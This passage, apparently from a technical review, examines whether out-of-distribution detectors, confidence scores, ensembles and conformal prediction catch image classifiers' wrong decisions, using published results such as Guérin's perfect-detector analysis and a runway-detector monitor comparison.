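The *covariance* matrix Σ describes how much the features vary around their class averages and how they vary together. The formula gives the negative of the squared *Mahalanobis distance*, which counts a deviation more heavily when the feature normally varies little. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 1. An input 2 units from the class average on the first feature scores −(2/2)² = −1, while one 2 units away on the second scores −(2/1)² = −4. The detector flags inputs that score below a threshold.

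Lee and colleagues tested this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset as the OOD images. They set each detector to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images. A detector that used only the network's confidence caught 32% of the house numbers, and the distance score caught 55%. The distance score caught 96% when they also altered each image slightly before scoring it and combined the scores from several layers.

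*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) introduced the bounding boxes that Wu and colleagues later extended to detect wrong decisions. The 2019 monitor rejects any decision whose feature values fall outside the boxes for the predicted class.

Henzinger and colleagues show that if no further input from a known class could enlarge the boxes, an input that raises an alarm never belongs to the predicted class. But nobody can confirm this condition from a limited set of examples. Even if it held, an input inside a box could still be misclassified.

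Other detectors use the output layer, which gives each class a raw score called a *logit*. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and the highest of these is the usual confidence score. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 12, 2 and 2 give the same probabilities as 7, −3 and −3. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep the information about their overall size by calculating an *energy*:

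E(x) = −T × log(e^(f₁(x)/T) + ... + e^(f_K(x)/T))

Here f₁(x) to f_K(x) are the logits for the K classes, and T is a constant that can be set to 1. In the example above, the energies are about −12 and −7. Training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs, so the detector flags inputs with high energy. Liu and colleagues give a real case in which a network's confidence was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.99 for a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

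On six OOD datasets, with detectors set to accept 95% of ordinary images, the energy score reduced the average share of OOD images wrongly accepted from 51% to 33%. On pictures of textures, however, it separated OOD images from ordinary ones less well overall than confidence did (an AUROC of 0.85 instead of 0.89).

New detectors still build on the energy score. *TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes get higher logits than others regardless of the input, so a low energy may reflect the class more than the image. It therefore subtracts each class's average logit before calculating the energy, then combines the result with other signals.

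### When unfamiliar images look more likely

A more direct approach is to model how probable each image is under the training distribution and reject the improbable ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. They trained Glow, a model that assigns a probability density to every possible image, and measured how well it predicted familiar and unfamiliar images. The results are in bits per dimension, where a *lower* number means the images are more likely under the model.

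| Training data | Training images | New images from the same source | Images from another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.386 | 3.464 | House numbers: 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.902 | 2.958 | Handwritten digits: 1.833 |

The density model Glow assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 pictures of animals and vehicles it was trained on. The difference was about one bit per dimension. Each image has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so a typical house number's density was higher by a factor of roughly 2 to the power of 3,000. Two other kinds of density model also assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers. But a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 pictures.

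A better density model wouldn't necessarily help. Li and colleagues explain this with an example in which each input is a single number. In-distribution inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and OOD inputs follow the same curve centred on 2. A perfect model of the in-distribution inputs assigns the same likelihood to −2 and 2, although an input of −2 is almost certainly in-distribution. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, would have a higher AUROC of about 0.92, because it assigns lower likelihoods to larger numbers, which are more likely to be OOD in this example.

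An input's density under the training distribution isn't enough to show whether it came from another distribution. That also depends on how likely the input would be under the other distribution, which developers usually don't know. Li and colleagues saw the same effect with real features. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each ImageNet class, and as they deliberately made the fit worse, out-of-distribution detection steadily improved.

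### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

Li and colleagues' airplane example suggests that feature distances and confidence scores have a related weakness, because a classifier needs to learn only the features that separate its own classes. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score separated OOD from ordinary images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

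To estimate how well any feature-based detector could separate ordinary inputs from out-of-distribution (OOD) ones, researchers trained a simple classifier on labelled features of both kinds. Real detectors don't have labelled examples of the OOD inputs they will meet. With ImageNet as the ordinary data and a difficult set of new classes as the OOD data, the classifier's AUROC was still more than 5 points below perfect, even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. Better distance measures can't recover information that the features don't contain.

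Uncertainty about the label is also different from unfamiliarity. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, detectors that used the output layer accepted over 60% of OOD images on average when set to accept 95% of ordinary ones. They also flagged ordinary images that contain several objects, because more than one label could apply, and separated these from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

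Whether this second result is a fault depends on what the alarm is for. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a cup may closely resemble the training images, but if the dataset accepts only one label, the network could easily choose the wrong one. Flagging the photograph would count as a false alarm in a test of OOD detection but might be a correct warning in a test of error detection.

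Adding OOD examples to the training data doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards, porcupines, and a third class for "anything else", made up of cups and skyscrapers. It put bottles and cans in the third class, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble the first two classes. Training a network to be uncertain about a set of outside images reduced accuracy on ordinary classes under changed conditions by more than 10%.

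### How many errors would a perfect OOD detector catch?

Guérin and colleagues argue that unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error, and that researchers don't need a proxy when they can count errors directly in labelled data. This objection would apply even if OOD detection worked perfectly.

Their brightened CIFAR-10 pictures, on which accuracy falls gradually, show how detecting OOD inputs differs from catching wrong decisions. Suppose all brightened pictures count as OOD and a detector flags every one of them and no others. The table shows how well its alarms would identify wrong decisions in a test on 10,000 ordinary pictures and 10,000 brightened ones. The last row replaces the brightened pictures with novel-class inputs, which the network always gets wrong.

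| OOD pictures | Errors among them | Alarm precision | Alarm recall | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness factor 2 | 1,960 | 20% | 76% | 1.5 |
| Brightness factor 3 | 4,480 | 45% | 88% | 1.8 |
| Brightness factor 4 | 6,210 | 62% | 91% | 1.8 |
| Novel classes | 10,000 | 100% | 94% | 1.9 |

The detector misses the same 630 errors in every row because the network makes them on ordinary pictures. At a brightness factor of 2, four in five of its alarms are false.

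The high recall depends on a large share of the inputs being OOD. If only 100 of 10,000 inputs belonged to novel classes, the network would make about 624 errors on the other 9,900. A perfect OOD detector would then catch 100 of 724 errors, a recall of 14%, although its precision would still be 100% and its lift about 14.

Guérin and colleagues ran this kind of test on a larger scale. They paired each of three image collections (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) with nine OOD sets: three of novel classes, three with covariate shift (brightness, blur and coarse pixels) and three of adversarial attacks. They used two networks for each of the 27 pairs, which gave 54 cases. Because they knew which images were OOD, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and measure how well it caught the networks' errors.

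For novel classes, the detector's precision was always 1, because a network can't correctly classify an image from a class it wasn't trained on. But its median recall was below 0.93, so in most cases more than 7% of the errors were on familiar images that the detector accepted. Recall was even lower for covariate shift and adversarial attacks. Precision also fell, because the networks classified many of the altered images correctly. Guérin and colleagues conclude that even a perfect result in an OOD test can give a false sense of safety.

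#### Do the best OOD detectors also catch the most errors?

OOD tests could still be useful if the monitors that do best on them were also the best at catching errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors: the Mahalanobis score, Henzinger and colleagues' boxes, confidence, energy, and versions of confidence and energy that first limit unusually large feature values (ReAct). They ranked each pair of monitors twice, once on detecting OOD images and once on detecting errors.

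The monitors ranked differently for catching errors than for detecting OOD images. The boxes clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for OOD images, and the benefit of ReAct was easier to see when the goal was to catch errors. A developer who chose a monitor from OOD results could therefore overlook one that is better at catching errors. Except for the boxes, which need no threshold, each monitor used the threshold that gave it the best balance of precision and recall on the test. The other monitors might do worse in operation, where nobody knows the best threshold in advance.

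#### Leaving out the network's own mistakes

A monitor meant to catch errors shouldn't treat the network's mistakes on its training data as examples of normal behaviour. One of Guérin and colleagues' networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but if the monitor uses boxes, a single outlying image can stretch a box, and the monitor will then accept everything in the added space.

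Cheng and colleagues, and Henzinger and colleagues, had already left misclassified training images out when building their monitors. Guérin and colleagues tested the effect of doing this with a simple version of the boxes. Across the 54 cases, it raised average recall for errors from 0.75 to 0.77. Average precision rounded to 0.68 with or without the misclassified images, although a statistical test found a slight decline. The gain is small, but removing the images takes almost no extra work because developers already know the correct answers for the training data.

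### Three monitors on one landing system

Dario and colleagues compared different kinds of monitor on the runway detector in April 2026. They use the term "OOD monitor" only for checks on the input itself. They class monitors based on internal features as model-scope monitors, because they think an alarm from one could mean either that the input is unusual or that the network has misread it. By this definition, the Mahalanobis, box and energy scores are not OOD monitors.

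Their design-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the specified limits. The OOD monitor measures four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, or how unpredictable the pixel values are) and flags values that were extreme or absent in training. The model-scope monitor draws boxes around the features of correct detections. On 2,212 ordinary test images, 20.2% of which the detector got wrong, their figures give these results:

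| Monitor | Images flagged | Alarm precision | Alarm recall | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design conditions | 20.5% | 22% | 23% | 1.1 |
| OOD | 19.1% | 21% | 20% | 1.1 |
| Model scope | 10.6% | 38% | 20% | 1.9 |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 48% | 1.2 |

The model-scope monitor caught as many errors as the OOD monitor with about half as many alarms. Together, the three monitors caught nearly half the errors, but they flagged 41% of all images, and flagging that many at random would catch 41% of the errors. Three unrelated alarms with the same individual recalls would catch even more, about 51%. Dario and colleagues take the combined result as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but it is weak evidence that each one finds a distinct kind of error.

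Dario and colleagues then degraded the same images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The OOD monitor now seemed much better, since it caught every error in six of the fifteen conditions. But it did so by flagging practically every image. A selection of the conditions shows the problem:

| Condition | Detector's error rate | Images flagged by OOD monitor | Lift of OOD monitor | Lift of model-scope monitor |
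|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, mild | 24% | 40% | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Fog, severe | 29% | 95% | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 19% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42% | 100% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Noise, severe | 82% | 100% | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Within each of the fifteen conditions, the OOD monitor's lift was between 0.8 and 1.05, so its alarms were almost no help in predicting which images the detector would get wrong. In severe fog, the monitor rejected 95% of the images, although the detector was right on 71% of them.

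An OOD monitor can still be useful when conditions vary. Suppose half the images are ordinary and half have severe noise, which makes the overall error rate 51%. The monitor flags all the noisy images and about a fifth of the ordinary ones, giving it a precision of 72%, a recall of 84% and a lift of 1.4. These results come from detecting a group of images with a high error rate, even though the monitor can't distinguish right from wrong decisions within that group.

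By contrast, the model-scope monitor's alarms still fell disproportionately on errors in fog, but in severe noise they fell mostly on the few images that the detector got right. The noise presumably distorted the internal features that the monitor relies on. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend checking the input first and using the model-scope monitor on inputs that pass. They also conclude that all their monitors reject too many correct decisions for use in safety-critical systems.

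### Grading unfamiliarity by human difficulty

Fog can be light or dense, so labelling an image only as familiar or unfamiliar discards useful information. Image filter settings don't provide a common scale either, because nobody can say how much blur is equivalent to a given loss of contrast. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) propose measuring unfamiliarity by how difficult people find the images.

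They used existing results from people who had sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories, with four participants for each of 65 combinations of distortion and severity. They converted each accuracy p into a logit, here log(p / (1 − p)), and calculated an OOD score for each condition:

Δ = (l_d − l_u) / s_u

Here l_d is the average logit on the distorted pictures, l_u is the average on the undistorted ones, and s_u is the standard deviation on the undistorted ones. For example, accuracies of about 95% without distortion and 82% with it correspond to logits of 3 and 1.5. If s_u is 0.5, the score is −3, meaning people did three standard deviations worse than on undistorted pictures.

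Xu and colleagues used a statistical model to sort the conditions into four groups: reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD. People did no better than chance on the extreme group, so those pictures may no longer contain enough information to identify the object. This helps with Guérin and colleagues' question of whether the original label still applies to a heavily corrupted image. If no person can recognise a dog in the picture, it is hard to say that a network should label it "dog".

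But the score can't replace measuring the network's own errors. Convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier, made errors more like people's than vision transformers did in the near-OOD group, but less like people's in the far-OOD group. People also agreed with each other more than with any of the models. Pictures that are equally hard for people can therefore be hard for one network and easy for another. Guérin and colleagues make the same objection to OOD benchmarks chosen by human judges.

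The score also applies to a whole condition, such as a particular level of blur, so it doesn't identify which blurred images a network will misclassify. Guérin and colleagues mention a similar definition that does use the network, in which a set of images counts as OOD if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. That could help an operator notice that performance has declined over a period, but not decide whether to accept a single answer.

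### The case for OOD detection

Safety engineers have a reason to detect unfamiliar inputs even if the alarms don't match errors well. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that developers may not know every condition a vehicle or robot will meet, and that some situations are too dangerous or expensive to collect data on. Developers can measure errors only on the examples they have, so if their labelled data contain no flooded roads, a monitor's recall on those data doesn't measure how it would perform in a flood. An alarm for unfamiliar conditions at least warns the operator that the test results may no longer apply.

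Part of the disagreement is over what counts as out-of-distribution (OOD). Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic-sign detector developed for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions it was designed for. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The network may also fail to learn a third sign that is well represented in the data. Hodge and colleagues count all three as OOD in some sense, whereas Guérin and colleagues would call the third an error on a familiar input. An OOD detector that found all three would catch many more errors than one that only compared inputs with the training data.

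Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, treat unfamiliarity as worth detecting for its own sake. They hold that a good detector should separate OOD images from familiar ones, whether or not the network classifies the familiar ones correctly. By this standard, a detector is right to accept a familiar image that the network misclassifies, whereas Guérin and colleagues would count this as a dangerous miss.

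Krumpl and colleagues also found that making a classifier more accurate doesn't necessarily improve its OOD detection. They applied 21 existing detectors to 56 versions of the same network, which differed only in their ImageNet training. Detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard version. Beyond that, it declined slightly, although the correlation was very weak (−0.08). A developer who retrains a network to reduce its errors should therefore test its OOD detector again.

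Guérin and colleagues recommend including OOD examples in tests of error detection, which few such studies do. Someone still has to choose the examples, and a good result on blurred images and house numbers doesn't guarantee a good result on other inputs the system later receives.

Evaluations also need to report recall separately for novel classes, because a single figure for all errors can hide a failure to detect them. In the earlier example with 100 novel-class inputs among 10,000, a monitor could catch every ordinary error, miss every novel-class input, and still have a recall of 86%. Such a monitor could let the bird classifier in NIST's example accept every apple.

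*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proposes using two scores, one for whether the input is in-distribution and one for whether the answer is likely to be correct. The system accepts a decision only if each score passes its own threshold. Improving one kind of detection can worsen the other. In the paper's experiments, training a network on CIFAR-100 with CutMix, a method that combines parts of different images, made it better at detecting handwritten digits as out-of-distribution but made its confidence a worse guide to errors on ordinary images.

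To compare systems, they count an accepted decision as a success only if the input is in-distribution and the answer is correct. They then search for the pair of thresholds that best balances accepting correct decisions and rejecting everything else. Two scores did better than one in their tests, but the comparison favours using two. A pair of thresholds can always match a single threshold if the second is set so low that it rejects nothing, and the search uses the correct answers for the test images.

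Adding an out-of-distribution (OOD) score to confidence helped considerably when the OOD images were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar.

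## Do a model's uncertainty estimates show which decisions are wrong?

The second score in such a system is usually the network's own confidence, which the network already computes for every decision. If low confidence already identifies most wrong answers, a more elaborate monitor has to find errors that the network makes with high confidence.

### What 80% confidence means

Softmax turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose a network's logits for "robin", "wren" and "sparrow" are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the network answers "robin" with 67% confidence. This calculation doesn't ensure that two-thirds of the answers given with 67% confidence are right.

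If confidence does match accuracy, the network is *calibrated*. *UQMIA* (2026), a tutorial on medical imaging, gives the usual definition: among cases with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. A hypothetical network might fall short like this:

| Confidence | Decisions | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 720 | 90% | 5 points |
| 60% | 200 | 100 | 50% | 10 points |

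The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of decisions in each group. Here it is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 percentage points.

This network is overconfident in both groups, but its confidence still helps identify errors. Flagging the 200 less confident decisions would catch 100 of the 180 errors, with a precision of 50% and a lift of 2.8. Good calibration is a different property from good error detection. A second network that gave all 1,000 decisions 82% confidence and got 820 right would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence couldn't distinguish errors from correct answers.

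Engineers often repair calibration with *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by a constant T chosen on labelled data. With T = 2, the robin's 67% becomes 51%. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, write that this leaves the ranking of decisions by confidence unchanged. That is true for two classes, but not always for three or more. For example, logits of 20, 18 and 0 give 88% confidence, and logits of 3, 0 and 0 give 91%. At T = 2 the order reverses, with 73% for the first and 69% for the second.

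On ordinary images, a model's plain confidence score is usually lower for wrong decisions than for correct ones. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 that misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images. The network's confidence separated right from wrong decisions with an AUROC of 0.923.

### Blurred birds, rare birds and apples

Researchers usually divide the causes of low confidence into two kinds. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give a standard introduction to the distinction in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness or overlap in the data, as when two species look the same in a picture. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge about how inputs relate to answers, and it should shrink with more training data.

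The two kinds of uncertainty seem to match NIST's (2021) two examples of knowledge limits, the blurred bird and the apple. The match is fairly good for the blurred bird. If the blur has erased the markings that separate two species, more blurred training pictures won't bring them back. But *JUCAL* (2026) points out that people can reduce this supposedly irreducible uncertainty by measuring something else. A sharper photograph or a recording of the bird's song might show which species it is.

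The apple is a weaker example of epistemic uncertainty. The network has never seen one, but more pictures of birds wouldn't help, because no species name is correct. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) puts such cases in a separate category, *ontological* uncertainty, which concerns whether the variables and categories are adequate. A rare species with only a few training pictures is a better example of epistemic uncertainty.

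| Input | What is missing | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred robin | Detail in the picture | A sharper picture |
| Rare species | Training examples | More pictures of that species |
| Apple | A correct answer on the list | A new answer, such as "no bird" |

Collecting more data doesn't always remove epistemic uncertainty either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty that isn't aleatoric remains however much data the system gets from its usual source, but disappears with one observation obtained in another way. Suppose a bird on a remote island belongs to one of two species, and no wildlife camera has ever covered the island. One visit would show which species it is, but millions more pictures from the existing cameras would not.

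Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty measures. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers someone who has narrowed the possible models down to two opposite ones. A simple case is a coin that has either two heads or two tails. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the remaining models, but close to zero if it means the number of models still possible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes such contradictions to the division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic, which gives researchers two terms for a larger number of quantities they want to measure.

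### High confidence far from the training data

A system could reject the apple without any special detector if its confidence always fell on unfamiliar inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network does the opposite when inputs are far enough away. In a *ReLU network*, each neuron outputs its value if that value is positive and zero otherwise. The proof has four steps:

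1. As long as the same neurons stay on, the network only multiplies and adds, so every logit is a linear function of the input. The inputs therefore fall into a finite number of flat-sided regions, with one linear formula for each.
2. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The results lie on a straight ray. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are finitely many, the ray eventually stays in one region for good.
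3. In that region, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are constants. The difference between the top class k and any other class l is α(v_k − v_l) · x + (a_k − a_l). For almost every x, this grows without limit as α increases, provided that no two classes share the same v.
4. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the confidence approaches 100%.

With two classes and logits of a and −a, the difference is 2a and the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−2a)), which is 88% at a = 1 and 99.8% at a = 3. If the difference grows without limit, confidence approaches 100%. Temperature scaling can't prevent this, because the difference still grows without limit after it is divided by the temperature T.

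The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, since pixel values have a fixed range and can't be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues therefore also experimented with images of random noise, multiplying the pixel values until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. This took a median factor of 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and 1.5 for a digit network. When they cut the pixel values back to the valid range, normally trained networks still gave over 98% of the images more than 95% confidence.

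They also tried a remedy. They mixed noise images into the training data and trained the network to give all classes equal probability on them, including on the most misleading variations of each noise image. The table gives the average confidence of two CIFAR-10 networks:

| Images shown | Normal training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
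| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.4% |

The normal network's confidence fell on foreign images, but not enough for a useful threshold. A threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of the house numbers. Training with noise fixed much of this problem without reducing accuracy. It did not help with CIFAR-100, whose pictures of objects and animals look much more like the training images than house numbers do.

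Changing the architecture can prevent a network from becoming arbitrarily confident far from its training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the output and proves that this class dominates the original ones as inputs move away from the training data. Like the original theorem, this result concerns extreme distances, so it doesn't ensure low confidence on an unfamiliar animal photographed in ordinary light.

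### What ensembles compute

An *ensemble* consists of several networks trained separately for the same task. The system averages their probabilities, and it can also measure how much they disagree. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*, use this formula:

disagreement = H(average of the members' probabilities) − average of H(each member's probabilities)

Here H is *entropy*, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is 0 for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even split between two. Suppose an ensemble has two networks:

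| First network | Second network | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin 50%, wren 50% | Robin 50%, wren 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Robin 100% | Wren 100% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

Both rows have the same averaged probabilities, so the ensemble's confidence is 50% in each. Researchers often treat the members' average entropy as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty and their disagreement as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Another method, *Monte Carlo dropout*, takes less compute. It runs one network many times with different neurons randomly switched off and treats each run as an ensemble member.

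No theorem guarantees that an ensemble's members will disagree where data are lacking. They usually learn from the same examples, so if the training data contain no huskies in snow, every member may label one a wolf. The result of Hein and colleagues also applies to each member, so each approaches 100% confidence far from the data, and the ensemble remains uncertain only if its members predict different classes.

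Belghazi and Lopez-Paz's 2021 test bed was an early large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty. They trained networks on 266 ImageNet classes and tested whether the uncertainty scores could pick out images from 266 other classes. Ensembles of ordinary networks performed best, along with MIMO, a single network that learns to classify several images at once. This result doesn't show that ensembles are best at catching mistakes on familiar classes.

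Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also don't separate the two cleanly. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that on ImageNet the estimates rise and fall together far more than the underlying quantities do. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how to represent uncertainty, the same benchmark found that aleatoric estimates detected OOD inputs better than epistemic ones, even though epistemic uncertainty is meant to reflect what a model doesn't know.

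### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* does come with a guarantee. Instead of one answer, it usually gives a list of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. For a 90% guarantee with 99 labelled calibration pictures, the procedure is:

1. For each picture, compute 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true species.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
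3. For a new picture, list every species that scores 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%.

If the network gives 55% to "robin", 30% to "wren" and 10% to "sparrow", the list contains "robin" and "wren". The guarantee follows from ranking the new picture's score among the calibration scores. If the new picture comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the 90th smallest calibration score only if its rank is 91 or more, which happens at most 10% of the time. This holds for any network, however badly calibrated.

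The 90% is an average over all pictures, though, and it doesn't limit the error rate of the decisions a system accepts. Suppose 60 of 100 pictures get a list with one species, and nine of those lists are wrong. The other 40 get longer lists, one of which lacks the true species. Overall, 90% of the lists contain the true species, but a system that acted on every one-species list would be wrong 15% of the time.

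Gogulapati used a different statistical method that covers accepted decisions directly. For each possible threshold, the method counts the errors among the accepted calibration images and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. Gogulapati required the limits for all 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size to hold together with 95% probability, which makes each limit strict. Even if a threshold produces no errors, there must be at least 171 accepted calibration images before its upper limit falls to 5%.

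With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% limit, a threshold on the entropy of the network's probabilities accepted 84.82% of the test images. Of the accepted decisions, 2.05% were wrong, well within the guaranteed limit. The threshold rejected 1,518 images, including about 534 of the 708 errors, which gives a recall of 75%, a precision of 35% and a lift of 5. Almost two in three rejected decisions were therefore correct.

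Both guarantees require the calibration images and the new inputs to come from the same source, so they fail when the data shift. If half the incoming pictures showed apples, the 90% lists would omit the correct label about 55% of the time, and the system would still report 90%. An ensemble has no such guarantee, and its estimates can also deteriorate when the data shift.

A guarantee can also cover false alarms without covering missed failures. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses conformal prediction to set a failure alarm for robots. This limits the probability of a false alarm during a successful run under familiar conditions. An alarm that never sounded would meet that limit, so the researchers separately measured how many failures their alarm caught. They also relied on experiments to assess how it performed when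 conditions changed.

### Which scores catch the most errors?

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) noticed that researchers in several fields claimed to detect a classifier's failures but tested their methods in incompatible ways. They ran methods from all these fields through the same tests and scored them against the classifier's actual errors.

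Their main measure is the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC). To calculate it, we sort the decisions from most to least confident, accept them one at a time, calculate the error rate among those accepted so far after each step, and average these rates. If five decisions in this order are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and their average is 0.197. If both errors came last, the average would be 0.13. A lower AURC is better, and a system can lower it by making fewer mistakes or by ranking its mistakes lower in confidence.

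Across realistic sources of failure, none of the methods from the literature beat the softmax baselines, which were plain confidence and confidence averaged over dropout runs. The figures for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100 images are typical (AURC × 1,000):

| Test images | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Unfamiliar varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
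| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

Confidence did better wherever the correct answer was one of the network's known classes, and distance did better on two of the three sets of new classes. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that OOD methods have an advantage only on new classes very different from the known ones. The results here don't fit this conclusion neatly, because distance did better on CIFAR-10, whose classes are fairly similar to the known ones, but worse on house numbers.

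Averaging over dropout runs improved a convolutional network's AURC from 62.3 to 52.6 on ordinary wildlife-camera images, but it worsened a vision transformer's AURC from 62.5 to 304 on tissue images from other hospitals. Jaeger and colleagues expected measures of disagreement to do especially well on new classes, where epistemic uncertainty should be high, but found no such advantage.

Rounding can also make confidence look worse at detecting errors than it is. Computers usually store confidence as a 32-bit number, and values very close to 1 are rounded to exactly 1, which erases their order. This happened to 82% of a vision transformer's CIFAR-10 decisions. The AUROC for detecting errors from its confidence was 0.86 with 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit numbers. Researchers who overlook this when comparing methods could credit a new method with an improvement that higher numerical precision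 would have provided.

Newer studies largely agree. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared 19 existing scores with their own, CANARY, on corrupted, stylised and deliberately difficult ImageNet pictures. These are some of the average AUROCs for errors on three networks:

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
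| Energy | 0.7739 | 0.7601 | 0.6746 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| CANARY (confidence and distance) | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

On the first network, the Mahalanobis distance was worse than chance at telling correct decisions from wrong ones, because correct decisions tended to score as less familiar. A score can therefore be useless on one network even if it works acceptably on another.

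Kalita and Singh tested the idea that a trustworthy answer should survive small changes to the image. They rotated, blurred and otherwise slightly altered each image, then recorded how often the label changed and how far the confidence moved. On unaltered test data, these measures predicted errors less well than confidence did in every family of models, and for one group of networks they took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

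Their explanation is that stability mostly repeats what confidence already measures. Let the *margin* γ be the difference between the two highest logits, and let Δ be the change in the logits when someone alters the image. The label can change only if

γ ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖,

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the change. If the top logits are 5 and 3, the margin is 2, and Δ needs a length of at least 1.41. The winner might fall by 1 while the runner-up rises by 1, for instance. Answers with large margins are therefore stable, and they also have high confidence. Among decisions with similar margins, the size of the change predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515, barely better than chance.

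Stability did help where something had distorted the confidence. It detected errors on noisy CIFAR-10 images better than the margin. It also separated ordinary images from adversarially altered ones with an AUROC of 0.83, versus 0.37 for confidence. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it, but the attack then succeeds much less often.

### Does a familiarity score add anything to confidence?

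A score that is weaker than confidence could still be useful if it caught different errors. Gogulapati tested this with a logistic regression, a simple formula that estimated the probability of an error from confidence, entropy, and the distance between an image's features and the average for its predicted class. Including the distance lowered the AUROC from 0.9235 to 0.8814 and, at the same 5% limit, reduced the share of images the system accepted from 84.82% to 80.61%.

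In principle, more information shouldn't make a prediction worse, but the data used to fit the formula contained only 76 errors, and the fitting procedure doesn't optimize the ranking. The distance measure was also simple and ignored how features vary together. The experiment used one dataset and one trained network, so it is evidence against only this particular combination.

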